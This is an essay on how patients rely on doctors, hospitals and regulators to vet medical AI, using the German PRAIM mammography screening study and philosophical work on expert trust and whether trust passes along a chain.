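# When the public relies on professionals to vet AI

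## What it means to rely on a professional's judgment of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help to read medical scans, prepare legal documents and screen job applicants, but most of the people affected by their answers cannot judge whether those answers are any good. They rely on an intermediary, such as a doctor, lawyer, hospital or regulator, to judge the AI system for them. This arrangement is broadly an old one, since patients have never been able to check a blood test either. AI complicates it by giving its own answer to the question that the patient brought to the doctor.

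For example, a 58-year-old woman has her regular mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, in Germany's national breast cancer screening programme. A radiographer takes four images. Two radiologists, doctors who specialise in reading such images, look at them separately, and if either sees something suspicious, a group of colleagues meets to decide whether to call her back. At least one of the two radiologists uses software that has already scored her images. Later she receives only the result, which is that nothing suspicious was found.

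The woman is invented, but the set-up is real. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each examination, radiologists could choose between their ordinary viewing software and a viewer with an AI product, Vara MG. The product tags examinations it scores as clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If it scores an examination as highly suspicious, it shows nothing until the radiologist has read the images. If the radiologist then calls them unsuspicious, an alert appears with the suspect region marked, and the radiologist has to accept or reject it. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net. After statistical adjustment, readings with AI support found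 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without, and about the same share of women were called back. The woman therefore has some reason to be glad of the software, though she can't know what it did in her own case.

### Who relies on whom

The woman relies on the two radiologists. They can look at her images themselves, but much of what they know about the software comes from other people. In PRAIM they took the standard training for the device, which covered the meaning of the tags and alerts. The clinic relies on the European CE mark, a certification that a medical device needs before it can go on sale. The certifiers work largely from evidence the developer supplies.

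The developer, Vara, also relies on others, including radiologists themselves. It built its models from more than two million mammography images, with labels from radiologists' reports, biopsies and findings that radiologists had outlined by hand. As well as selling the software, Vara monitored its predictions live during the study, under the rules for devices already on the market.

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that members of the public are subject to AI rather than users of it. Nobody asks the woman whether she wants to adopt Vara MG, and she could not assess it if asked, let alone assess every other system that affects her life. Knowles and Richards conclude that someone in her position can only trust the wider system of rules and sanctions that keeps such products in order. That seems right for the far end of the chain. It fits the radiologist less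 well, because he or she has looked at the woman's images and can overrule the software, and the patients interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* did trust the human expert.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

First-order trust is direct trust in an AI system or its answers. A radiologist shows it by accepting the "normal" tag because the software has a good record. Second-order trust is trust in someone else's judgment of whether an AI system or its answer is reliable. The woman can have only this second kind.

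*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) uses similar terms in a slightly different sense. There, a first-order decision is the choice itself, and a second-order decision is about how to make that choice, for example by following a rule or handing it to an adviser. A radiologist who acts on AI advice has delegated in this sense, and whether the software deserves the delegation is a question one level up. The woman's case adds another person, because she delegates to someone who may also be delegating.

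Philosophers usually separate trust from mere reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Trust* takes the standard test from the philosopher Annette Baier, which is whether the party relied on can betray us. An alarm clock can't, because it can only break. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some further element, but they disagree about what that element is. Trust is also different from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party, who must be competent and willing to do the thing in question. So a patient may have excellent evidence for trusting a radiologist who turns out to be careless, or may trust a careful one only because of the white coat.

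By this test, "first-order trust" is a loose phrase. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) sets out the objection that people can only rely on technology, never trust it, and the reply that they rely on the tool and trust its supplier. Reliance does not require a favourable opinion. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) treat reliance as a behaviour, such as a physician accepting a system's predictions, which can occur with little or no trust. A radiologist with a long worklist might accept the tags without having any opinion of them.

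Philosophers usually describe trust as having three parts: A trusts B to do X. The woman trusts the radiologist to read mammograms. Judging mammography software is a different task, and being good at reading mammograms does not guarantee being good at it. If she has never thought about the software, she still relies on how the radiologist handles it, but she has not trusted anyone with that task.

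### What a sign-off can mean

The professional's sign-off on an AI answer is usually all that a layperson sees of the check. It might mean that the professional reached the answer independently, checked the AI's answer, or only had no reason to doubt the AI. In PRAIM, something close to all three happened side by side.

A radiologist who opens an untagged examination and forms an opinion before any alert can appear has reached it more or less alone. The opinion isn't fully independent, though, because the lack of a "normal" tag is itself a hint. Eisemann and colleagues learned from the radiologists that some of them read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their ordinary software for the rest, so the AI had already sorted the examinations before the supposedly unaided reading began.

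The safety net provides the clearest examples of radiologists checking the AI's answer. When a radiologist has judged images unsuspicious but the software flags them as suspicious, the radiologist looks again. This happened 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of those cases, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer. The median reading time for safety-net examinations was 99 seconds.

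Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those the software left unclassified. The shorter time does not prove that they trusted the tag, because clear images are quick to read with or without one. Radiologists in the AI group also sent 8,032 tagged examinations to the consensus meeting, and 20 of the women concerned had cancer, so they did not simply accept every tag. Still, reading time cannot show whether a radiologist examined the images and agreed with the tag or saw the tag and only glanced at them. Eisemann and colleagues themselves suggest that the tags may reduce needless callbacks partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of searching and judging for oneself.

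These differences decide what the woman's safety depends on. If the radiologist reached the answer alone, the woman would be no worse off even if the software were useless. If the radiologist checked the software's answer, her safety depends on the radiologist's catch rate, the share of wrong AI answers that the professional corrects. But if the radiologist merely had no reason to doubt the answer, the signature adds very little, and her safety depends almost entirely on the accuracy of the software and on whoever vetted it.

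She cannot tell which of these she got, because the result is the same in every case. The PRAIM sites told women that they used AI software, but nobody could have told a woman at her appointment how the radiologists would read her images, because they had not yet chosen a viewer. In 152,970 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, so a single result could rest on two sign-offs that meant different things. Other programmes may add more variants. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes several options for the British service, including one in which the software replaces a human reader.

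People seem to care about the difference once somebody points it out. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 570 members of the German public to imagine being patients at an eye clinic. When the doctor looked at the AI output together with the images, participants trusted the decision less if the AI had proposed a diagnosis than if it had only highlighted features. When the doctor judged the images first, that gap disappeared. Participants' willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly, and the visits were imagined, so the effect on real patients could be smaller. Baier's test suggests why the order might matter. A patient who assumed the doctor had reached the answer unaided, and later learns that the doctor simply accepted the AI's answer, could reasonably feel betrayed even if the answer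 was right.

### How a model can be wrong

Some AI errors are isolated, such as missing one faint cancer or flagging one harmless fold of skin. A second reader has a fair chance of catching them if that reader doesn't tend to make the same errors. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* provides some encouraging evidence that AI and human readers miss different cancers. Among 26 cancers on which they had disagreed, the median size was 9 mm for those the AI missed and 21 mm for those the humans missed. However, the researchers picked these cases because of the disagreement, so the results don't cover cancers that both would miss.

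Other errors follow a pattern, called a failure mode, in which the model does systematically worse on one group of patients or one kind of disease. Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, trained a model to sort small patches of mammograms into normal and possibly abnormal. It picked out 93% of the abnormal patches overall but only 81% of those with architectural distortion, where the breast tissue pulls out of its usual pattern, often without a distinct lump. Extremely dense tissue raised the risk of a false alarm about two and a half times. This was a research model working on cropped patches. Gaps of this kind are not inevitable, so each system has to be tested for them. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, which covers 306,839 British cases, workflows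 with AI matched or beat two human readers on every measure in every subgroup of age, breast density and ethnicity.

A model's performance can also decline when the model itself hasn't changed, because the patients or the machines have. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on mammograms from the British National Health Service. The system marked 6.3% of women for recall on one manufacturer's older machine and 10.9% on the same manufacturer's newer machine. The team then ran the system at two London services in late 2023 and early 2024, without affecting any patient's care. They had set its threshold, the score above which it recommends recall, using data from around 2016. It recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human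 readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team reset the thresholds, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The system could still rank suspicious images above unsuspicious ones about as well as before, but its original threshold no longer suited the clinics. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* similarly found that setting a separate threshold for each device cut the number of flagged examinations by nearly a third.

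Developers also change the models on purpose. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that approved commercial products receive regular updates, and Vara updated its models three times during PRAIM. Radiologists who have learned when to doubt the software may have learned this from a version that is no longer in use.

### Judging an answer and judging a system

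A case-level check tests whether one particular AI answer is right. Model-level vetting assesses how reliable the system is overall, for which patients or tasks, and whether that is changing. The distinction goes back at least to *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which separates trusting a prediction from trusting a model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assigns the two kinds of check to different people. In its example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans, the radiologist on duty corrects individual outputs. Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers use audit logs and regular reviews to watch for drift and for bias against particular groups, because such risks are "not visible at the individual case level". Regulators and compliance officers form a further layer of oversight.

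A single radiologist sees few cancers, as a rough calculation shows. If the 119 radiologists in PRAIM had shared the work evenly, with two readings for each of the 461,818 examinations, each would have done about 7,800 readings in 20 months. The programme found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women, so each radiologist would have seen fewer than 50. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader finds, to within five percentage points takes roughly 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in a subgroup. At that rate, a radiologist would need at least five years, even if every cancer she read came from that subgroup, and she would have to keep a careful tally throughout. Kelly and colleagues had two months of data from two whole screening services and still did not have enough cases for a conclusive analysis of fairness.

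Missed cancers are especially hard to learn from. The tagged examinations included 20 confirmed cancers. Two radiologists initially read each examination, so at most 40 of the 110 radiologists who contributed to the AI group saw one of these cancers at that stage. A cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed would be found months or years later, if the woman developed symptoms or returned for her next screening. A sudden rise in false alarms is easier to notice because somebody has to review each one.

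A radiologist may be very good at reading the image in front of her and still have no way of knowing whether the software has become less accurate for women with dense breasts or women imaged on a new machine. Much like her patient, she has to rely on whoever holds the aggregate figures to find that out.

The two tasks can overlap. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that individual cases can expose a bad model if someone selects them well and explains them. Their example was a text classifier that scored 94% on held-out data but sorted messages about atheism and Christianity partly by irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". Explaining a single prediction revealed this fault, which the score had not. Radiologists, however, take cases in worklist order, and the Vara tag came with no explanation. They can still help vet the model by reporting odd results, as Gaube and colleagues recommend,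 but these reports are only useful if somebody at the clinic or the vendor collects and compares them.

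## Whether trust can be passed along a chain

The woman with the clear mammogram relies on two radiologists, who in turn rely on a clinic, a certifier and a developer for much of what they know about the software. If somebody asked her why she was comfortable with this, she might say that her doctors wouldn't use the software if it didn't work. That short answer contains at least six claims:

1. The professional is competent in his or her own field and wants to do right by the client.
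2. That competence extends to judging the AI systems that people use in the field.
3. The professional exercises it on the AI answers that he or she signs off.
4. The professional exercises it independently of the AI, so that a wrong answer from the software does not drag the human judgment along with it.
5. The ability lasts, even after years of working with AI.
6. If any of this failed, the public would find out in time to stop relying on the professional.

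If all six are true, the argument goes, a person who cannot judge an AI system is justified in relying on its answer when a professional has accepted it.

Most of these claims are empirical. Researchers can test whether doctors are competent, whether they notice a failing model, whether they look before they sign, whether the software sways them and whether their skill fades. What "independently" means is a philosophical question, and so is whether knowing medicine and judging medical software are one competence or two. The claim that the public would find out is also empirical, but it raises a moral question about what doctors owe their patients. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, uses "disclosure thesis" for the view that clinicians must tell patients when they use such systems, and describes the view as commonly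 accepted. Even full disclosure of this kind would not tell patients that the software had started to fail.

The step from the six claims to the conclusion is entirely philosophical. It assumes that one person's good reasons can justify another person's belief.

The argument also depends on all six claims being true. If each were 90% likely and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53%. That figure is not an estimate, because the claims are surely not independent (a doctor who stops checking will probably lose the skill as well) and the software may be right even when nobody checks it. But it is easy to accept six claims that each sound safe and reach a conclusion that is much less safe than any of them.

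### Believing on someone else's evidence

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the classic defence of relying on experts in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He imagines that person A has evidence for a claim and person B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig argues that B's belief in the claim is then rational, even if B could never carry out or assess A's inquiry and might not understand it. Otherwise most of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

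Experts also rely on work they haven't checked themselves. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it. A radiologist who relies on a software developer's figures is doing nothing unusual by that standard.

For Hardwig, though, a chain of people who each rely on the next is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. B's reasons for trusting A are not themselves evidence for the claim, because hearing about A does not strengthen the case for it. The length of the chain doesn't matter much. A patient can have good reasons to believe that her doctor has good reasons to believe that a hospital committee has good reasons to believe that the software works, so long as the committee, or someone it relies on, has the evidence.

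A radiologist reading a single mammogram has much of the evidence in the images. The evidence for the software's reliability is the validation data, the results of running the software on cases where the right answer is known. Many radiologists will never have seen these data. Hardwig defines an expert as someone who has engaged in sustained and systematic inquiry into a question. By that definition, a radiologist with twenty years of practice is an expert on mammograms but may be close to a layperson on the software that reads them.

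Hardwig argues that laypeople should not overrule someone they acknowledge as an expert, because they can't judge whether their own objections are any good. But he thinks they may refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, argues in bad faith or is covering for colleagues. These are all faults of motive or honesty. A patient could rule them all out and still have a well-meaning doctor who has never looked into the software's track record.

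### Whether a patient can choose well

Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, worried that Hardwig's account left laypeople trusting experts blindly. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) gives the example of sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions, but you lose it if you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. So evidence about the speaker matters, even to a listener who knows nothing about the subject. Goldman's "novice/expert problem" is how someone who remains a novice can use such evidence to decide which of two rival experts to believe.

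Goldman proposed five tests for novices faced with disagreeing experts. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes through them and argues that novices cannot apply any of them properly without expertise of their own. A patient usually has one doctor and no dispute, and has to decide whether to accept that doctor's judgment of the software at all. The tests can still be tried on that decision.

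The first test is how well an expert argues and answers objections. The patient could ask the radiologist why he agreed with the software. Levy objects that smooth answers only show a layperson that the speaker knows the subject and talks well. Another problem is that the radiologist would probably explain what he saw in the images. He can do this fluently without knowing anything about the software, and the patient might not notice that he had answered a different question.

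Agreement from other experts looks more promising, since breast screening has a second reader, but Goldman gives it weight only to the extent that the experts are independent. In 107,769 of the PRAIM examinations, both radiologists used the AI viewer. If both saw the same "normal" tag, their agreement may partly reflect the tag. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that agreement without independence can still be worth something, and this seems right for a second reader who usually accepts the software's result but would object to a glaring mistake. But the patient can't know how often the second reader would object. Levy points out that scientists routinely and properly depend on one another, and that it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell when they do so too much.

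Goldman's third test is appraisal by "meta-experts", people who know who the experts are. Credentials count as a simple form of this appraisal. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, observes that meta-expertise is strictly speaking just expertise in a very specific domain. That matters here because the radiologist's qualification covers reading images and the CE mark covers the software, but neither covers whether this radiologist can tell when this software is wrong, which is what the patient wants to know.

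She could also look for interests and biases, and could reasonably ask, for instance, whether the software company pays the clinic. But the doctor also has a more ordinary incentive to agree with the software, since that is usually quicker than disputing its output. A doctor can also have automation bias without any motive, and could sincerely deny having it.

That leaves the track record. Levy uses the example of a car mechanic. If your new brake pads work, you know the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether you needed new ones. A screening patient learns even less. Cancer is so rare among screened women that a woman who is told she is clear would very probably stay well even if her radiologist were careless, so staying well is almost no evidence of how the radiologist handled the software.

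Levy compares a novice who tries to settle such matters to an expert who judges questions outside their own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. He still thinks the tests have some value. People use them to extend trust they already have, from a respected hospital to the doctors it employs, and from those doctors to the tools they choose. This works well if the hospital deserves the trust, but checking a doctor's certificates won't reveal whether it does.

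Levy relies on public disputes such as the one over climate change, where well-funded sceptics set out to imitate experts. Patients rarely meet a fake radiologist, so the argument applies less to a doctor's medical skill, for which a licence and a good reputation are decent evidence. These credentials are much weaker evidence of the doctor's judgment of AI, because hardly anyone has tried to certify that judgment or build a reputation on it.

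### The doctor as a novice

The doctor faces a version of the same problem with the software. *The Deception of Certainty* compares conflicts between a doctor and a machine learning system to the case of a novice with two disagreeing experts, although it also questions how often such conflicts will arise. Unlike the patient, the doctor has the advantage of her own opinion. Goldman describes how scientists rate a colleague by comparing the colleague's views with their own, a method known as direct calibration. A doctor can do this with software by noting how often it agrees with her. But the method fails where the software is better than the doctor, because she will count its correct answers as mistakes when they differ from hers.

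In *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, the philosopher Mark Alfano draws on earlier work to argue that people who are competent at something are usually better at judging the competence of others. Pianists are better than the average person at judging pianists, and doctors at judging doctors. This gives some reason to expect that doctors will judge AI better than their patients would, but no reason to assume that they judge it well. A doctor knows from her own training how doctors go wrong. She may know when a junior colleague has a case he can't handle, and what a tired colleague is likely to miss. Her training doesn't give her the same insight into software, which can miss cancers that a human would find obvious, or start raising false alarms because the clinic has bought a new scanner.

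### What passes down the chain

Even if a patient is right to trust her doctor, and the doctor is right to trust the software, it does not follow that the patient trusts the software, or that she should. Trust therefore differs from a transitive relation such as "taller than", which always passes down a chain.

Alfano (2015), in *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, argues that reliance is transitive but trust is not. If you rely on a pilot to fly you to London, and the pilot relies on the ground crew to maintain the plane, you rely on the ground crew whether you know it or not. Trust depends on your state of mind, so you can trust someone who trusts a person you distrust.

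Computer security researchers worry about whether trust can be passed along a chain because their systems have to work among strangers. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, uses the phrase "promiscuous transitivity" for the rule that if Alice trusts Bob, and Bob trusts Carol, then Alice automatically trusts Carol. Under this rule, if Bob decided to trust someone Alice believes is a thief, Alice would be trusting the thief too, possibly without knowing it, and would have lost control of her own risks.

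Even an honest recommendation can go wrong. In one of Christianson's examples, Bob sends Alice to Carol's garage because Carol has looked after his car well. But Carol does so because she fancies Bob, and Alice gets a worse deal. Bob's trust in Carol was justified, but his experience did not apply to Alice. Medical software can have the same problem. Its recall rate can jump from one mammography machine to the next, as the Google system's did, so a radiologist who recommended it from experience with one machine might mislead a colleague who had another.

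Christianson also tries to prove the rule, to see where the proof breaks. He treats trust as a rule of inference:

*A trusts B about X* means: if A believes that B says X, then A believes X.

Alice hears Carol say X and reasons that Bob, who trusts Carol, would believe X if he knew what Carol had said. Since Bob is competent, she concludes that X must be true. This reasoning is flawed because Carol's words may mean something different to Bob than to Alice. In a counterexample that Christianson adapts from his earlier work with Harbison, Carol holds the backup key to Bob's data, and an emergency forces her to either publish the key or destroy it. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string. Alice believes this, but Bob knows the message means that Carol has destroyed the key. Bob has said nothing to Alice and so has not betrayed her, but she now believes something false because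 she trusted whomever he trusted.

A mammogram tag could mislead in much the same way. A radiologist who knows the product understands that "normal" means only that the software gave the examination a low score, and that some women with cancer also received low scores. A patient who saw the tag in her medical record might think it meant she did not have cancer. The radiologist's trust in the tag depends on background knowledge that the patient does not have.

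This weakens the argument for delegated trust less than it might seem to. The patient only has to trust the radiologist who gives her the result, and doesn't have to trust the software or interpret its output. But reliance is transitive, so she still bears the risk that the software is wrong, even though she has no attitude towards it.

The patient would need what Alfano calls vicarious trust. You vicariously trust someone through an intermediary if you trust the intermediary, the intermediary trusts that person, and you trust the intermediary's judgment about who deserves trust in the matter at hand. That last condition is close to the claim that the professional's competence extends to AI. As a check, Alfano asks whether you would still trust the third party if you got to know them directly. For the patient, this could mean imagining that someone took her through the software's complete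 test results. If she would then be content to rely on it, the doctor chose well on her behalf, but if she would be appalled, she has grounds to doubt the doctor too.

Alfano thinks such doubts are often reasonable. If you give someone a job and discover that they have subcontracted part of it to a person you distrust, you will probably withdraw your trust, at least for that job. Trust need not pass down the chain, but refusing to pass it on gives you a reason to withdraw it from the person you first trusted.

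How good a reason this is depends on why you refuse. A patient who dislikes AI on principle and learns that her trusted doctor uses it has two attitudes that conflict. She could think less of the doctor or better of the software. She can't judge the software but presumably has some evidence about the doctor, so it would usually make more sense to think better of the software. It would be different if she knew, and the doctor didn't, that the software had done badly on patients like her.

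A sign-off can also work as what Alfano calls vouching, where one person accepts responsibility if another lets you down. A doctor who signs an AI answer has something to lose if it is wrong, which gives the patient another reason to accept it. That reason is weak if the doctor had no way of telling that the answer was wrong.

### Whether the last link can be trusted at all

Alfano's definitions were made for people, but this chain ends in software. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that we can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. On the main philosophical accounts, trust requires reliance and also that the other party cares about your interests, bears you goodwill, or has an obligation to you and would deserve blame for failing. Software has no motives, and it makes no sense to blame it.

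By itself, this is mostly a point about words, since the patient can agree that she relies on the software and trusts the doctor. Hatherley's more serious worry is that if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, they would be obliged to defer to it. The patient would still trust the doctor, but the software would be making the decision, and Hatherley expects the relationship to become shallower as a result.

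There are two decent replies. First, a doctor who defers has still chosen to defer and can answer for it. Hatherley himself says that after a fatal misdiagnosis we would look to the designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital, so the obligations still fall on people. Second, he deliberately considers only trust between individuals. *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2024) discusses his scepticism and turns to trust in institutions, which he leaves aside. Both replies seem to work as long as somebody in the chain has real room to decide. If a hospital's rules or workload leave the doctor no choice but to agree, the patient is trusting the doctor with a decision the doctor doesn't make.

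A doctor can lose the freedom to go against an AI system's output even when no rule requires following it. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, describe clinicians who cannot assess a system's output on the spot. They argue that these clinicians have a duty to comply, because going against the output would be a moral risk they could not justify at the time. Pozzi and colleagues call this harmful epistemic dependence.

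Suppose a system warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recommends antibiotics. The doctor sees no sign of it and can't find out what prompted the warning. He will have no defence if he ignores the warning and the patient dies, but few people will ask questions if he complies and it was a false alarm, so he complies and signs. Even if he is an excellent doctor, his skill played no part in the decision. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article on clinical AI in Africa, similarly warns that human oversight can remain "formally intact" while it weakens in substance, because practitioners defer to AI even when they have reasons for doubt.

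The obvious reply is that doctors act every day on laboratory results they can't check at the bedside, and nobody calls that harmful. Hardwig sees such dependence as part of being an expert. The duty to comply also depends on the doctor having good reason to think the system is reliable for patients like this one. Without such a reason, the duty disappears, because giving unnecessary antibiotics is a moral risk too. If this is right, the harm comes mainly from not knowing how good the system is, and better evidence about the model would reduce that harm more than an explanation of each warning would.

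This reply does not fully restore the argument for delegated trust. A doctor who complies because good evidence supports the system may be acting well, but he still isn't checking the answer. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma group existing proposals for handling disagreements between clinicians and AI into deferring to the AI, overruling it and getting a second opinion. At three in the morning, with a patient who may have sepsis, there might be no time for a second opinion. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven look for a remedy in how the clinician's working environment is designed, which would have to make checking possible before the emergency begins.

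### Trusting the system behind the doctor

Knowles and Richards would ask much less of the doctor. In their model, the public trusts the system of rules and sanctions if people can see it working. Trained auditors examine documentation on each AI system, and the public only needs to know that the auditors do this and can act on what they find. They suggest that explaining an AI system's workings to the public could even reduce trust, because it implies that ordinary people should do the checking. They argue this from theory and do not test it.

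Professionals still matter in this model, but as "access points", a term Knowles and Richards borrow from the sociologist Anthony Giddens for the places where people meet the representatives of a large, faceless system. A patient who never deals with the certification regime directly will judge it partly by how her doctor behaves. Similarly, customers judge a bank partly by its clerks, even though the clerks have never audited it.

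Levy reaches nearly the same conclusion. He rejects Goldman's tests as a foundation for trust and recommends changing the environment so that the signals people already follow better reflect reliability. He compares this to the trade associations and stock exchanges that developed when buyers and sellers no longer knew each other personally.

His argument is also a problem for Knowles and Richards, because a patient who can't tell a good expert from a bad one probably can't tell a good regulator from a bad one either. They would answer that the system should work in public, for instance by announcing when it withdraws a harmful product. Anyone can understand a withdrawal, but ten years without one are much harder to interpret, because they could mean either that the products were good or that nobody was checking them.

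The two models give different results when patients justifiably trust a doctor who uses a diagnostic AI every day but has never seen its validation data.

If this doctor examines each scan properly and reaches her own view, the missing data hardly matter for the argument about delegated trust. She has direct evidence about the patient and can judge it with her ordinary medical skill. An institution can't replace her, because even a perfectly run regulator can know only how often the software is right, say in 95% of cases, and not whether it is right about this patient.

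Now suppose the doctor mostly accepts the software's answers because she knows that a hospital committee tested it on local patients and reviews the results every few months. This meets Hardwig's standard because the chain, though one link longer, still ends in evidence. It is also how Knowles and Richards think things should work. But the claims that the professional is competent to judge AI and uses that competence are now false of the doctor, and if they are true of anyone, they are true of the committee. A patient who believes that her doctor personally vetted the software is mistaken, although the mistake does no harm.

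In the worst case, the doctor accepts the software's answers because the hospital bought it, the hospital bought it because it was certified, and the certifier relied on the developer's account of tests on quite different patients. Everyone in the chain has behaved more or less normally, but nobody has evidence that the software works for the people it is used on. Hardwig allows that the patient may still be rational in believing her doctor, because people can have good reasons to trust an expert who turns out to have no good reasons for what he says. Her belief is still unsupported, and the doctor's reputation makes that harder to notice. The institutional model explains the failure more clearly, because the fault lies with the hospital and the certifier, and a more conscientious doctor could not have corrected it by examining scans more carefully.

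These cases look alike to the patient. She could learn a little by asking who tested the software on patients like her, and who would tell the doctor if it got worse. She can notice whether the doctor has an answer, though Levy would rightly say that she can't evaluate it. A doctor who can't name anyone may still have read her scan correctly, but has given her no reason to rely on the software.

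## What patients and the public say they trust

Some patients see no reason to ask such questions. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, Berger, Håland and Solbjør (2025) interviewed 18 men with low-risk prostate cancer whose diagnosis had involved PROVIZ, an AI tool that analyses magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. One Norwegian man, whom the researchers call Ottar, said he is fine with an AI tool if the experts use it, have experience with it and trust it, because he has "no basis to question it".

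The men trusted the tool mostly because of their good experiences with hospitals and staff, rather than anything about the tool itself. One listed a hernia operation, a new knee joint and treatment for his shoulder, at three different hospitals, and said he had been very satisfied. Others talked about staff who took the time to explain things. The men also wanted somebody to answer for mistakes, and one said you can blame a doctor but not a machine. Understanding the software mattered less to them, and several had only a vague idea of what AI was or how their doctors had used it.

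They did not want the doctor to be a formality, though. One said he would treat a diagnosis from AI alone as a suggestion. Another imagined a doctor who dismissed the AI's warning a year before a cancer developed, and said this would damage his trust in the health system. These men expect the doctor to catch the software's mistakes and to avoid false overrides, where a doctor replaces a correct AI answer with a wrong one.

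All 18 men interviewed had agreed to the use of AI in their diagnosis, so the sample leaves out men who distrusted AI enough to refuse it. The interviews were also part of the research project that developed PROVIZ.

*Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* found more hesitation in a survey of 51 prostate cancer patients at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium. About 86% agreed that health care institutions provide the best quality of care, and 71% thought AI could improve the diagnosis of prostate cancer. But only 45% wanted an AI tool used in their own diagnosis, and another 45% were unsure. The 28 patients who were unsure or unwilling worried most about losing human contact and about who would be responsible for errors, and more often rated an inaccurate diagnosis as a moderate concern.

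In the interviews that followed, one patient said he doesn't ask a plumber what tools he uses, so he didn't need to hear about the doctor's. But patients may find it harder to check a doctor's work than a plumber's. Another patient wanted to know if AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

The researchers also interviewed 11 physicians, who were less sure of themselves than the plumber comparison suggests. Only three rated their technical knowledge of AI as good or excellent, and four rated it as poor or very poor. One radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". The physicians had the least confidence in AI in ambiguous cases, where they and their patients hoped it would help most. They accepted responsibility for errors but pointed out that they had no control over how the systems work.

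### How much a doctor's presence counts

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) measured how much a clinician matters to patients compared with other assurances. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At the clinic, a booth photographs the rash and an AI system makes an initial diagnosis. Each participant chose between two such visits, six times. The researchers varied the features of the visits at random to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a visit, averaged over the other features.

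| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
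| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known medical centre | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

Accuracy had the largest effect, but this depends on how accurate the software is to begin with. If it is already as good as a general practitioner, making it better than a specialist adds only about 13 points, less than the effect of having a clinician present.

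The researchers also told participants how accurate the software was, an advantage that patients rarely have. A real patient would have to take that figure from a doctor, a hospital or the company selling the product, and so would still be trusting somebody else's judgment. The experiment suggests that many people would judge an AI system by its accuracy if they could. It doesn't show whether they would care less about the clinician once they knew the accuracy, because the estimates average over combinations of the two. Participants also knew only that a clinician would be present, not what the clinician would do.

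Certification by the local hospital counted least, which is unfortunate because, as Bracic and colleagues point out, local review can show whether a system works where doctors use it. Data from two London services showed that the Google mammography system recommended recalling far too many women there, a problem that national approval could easily have missed.

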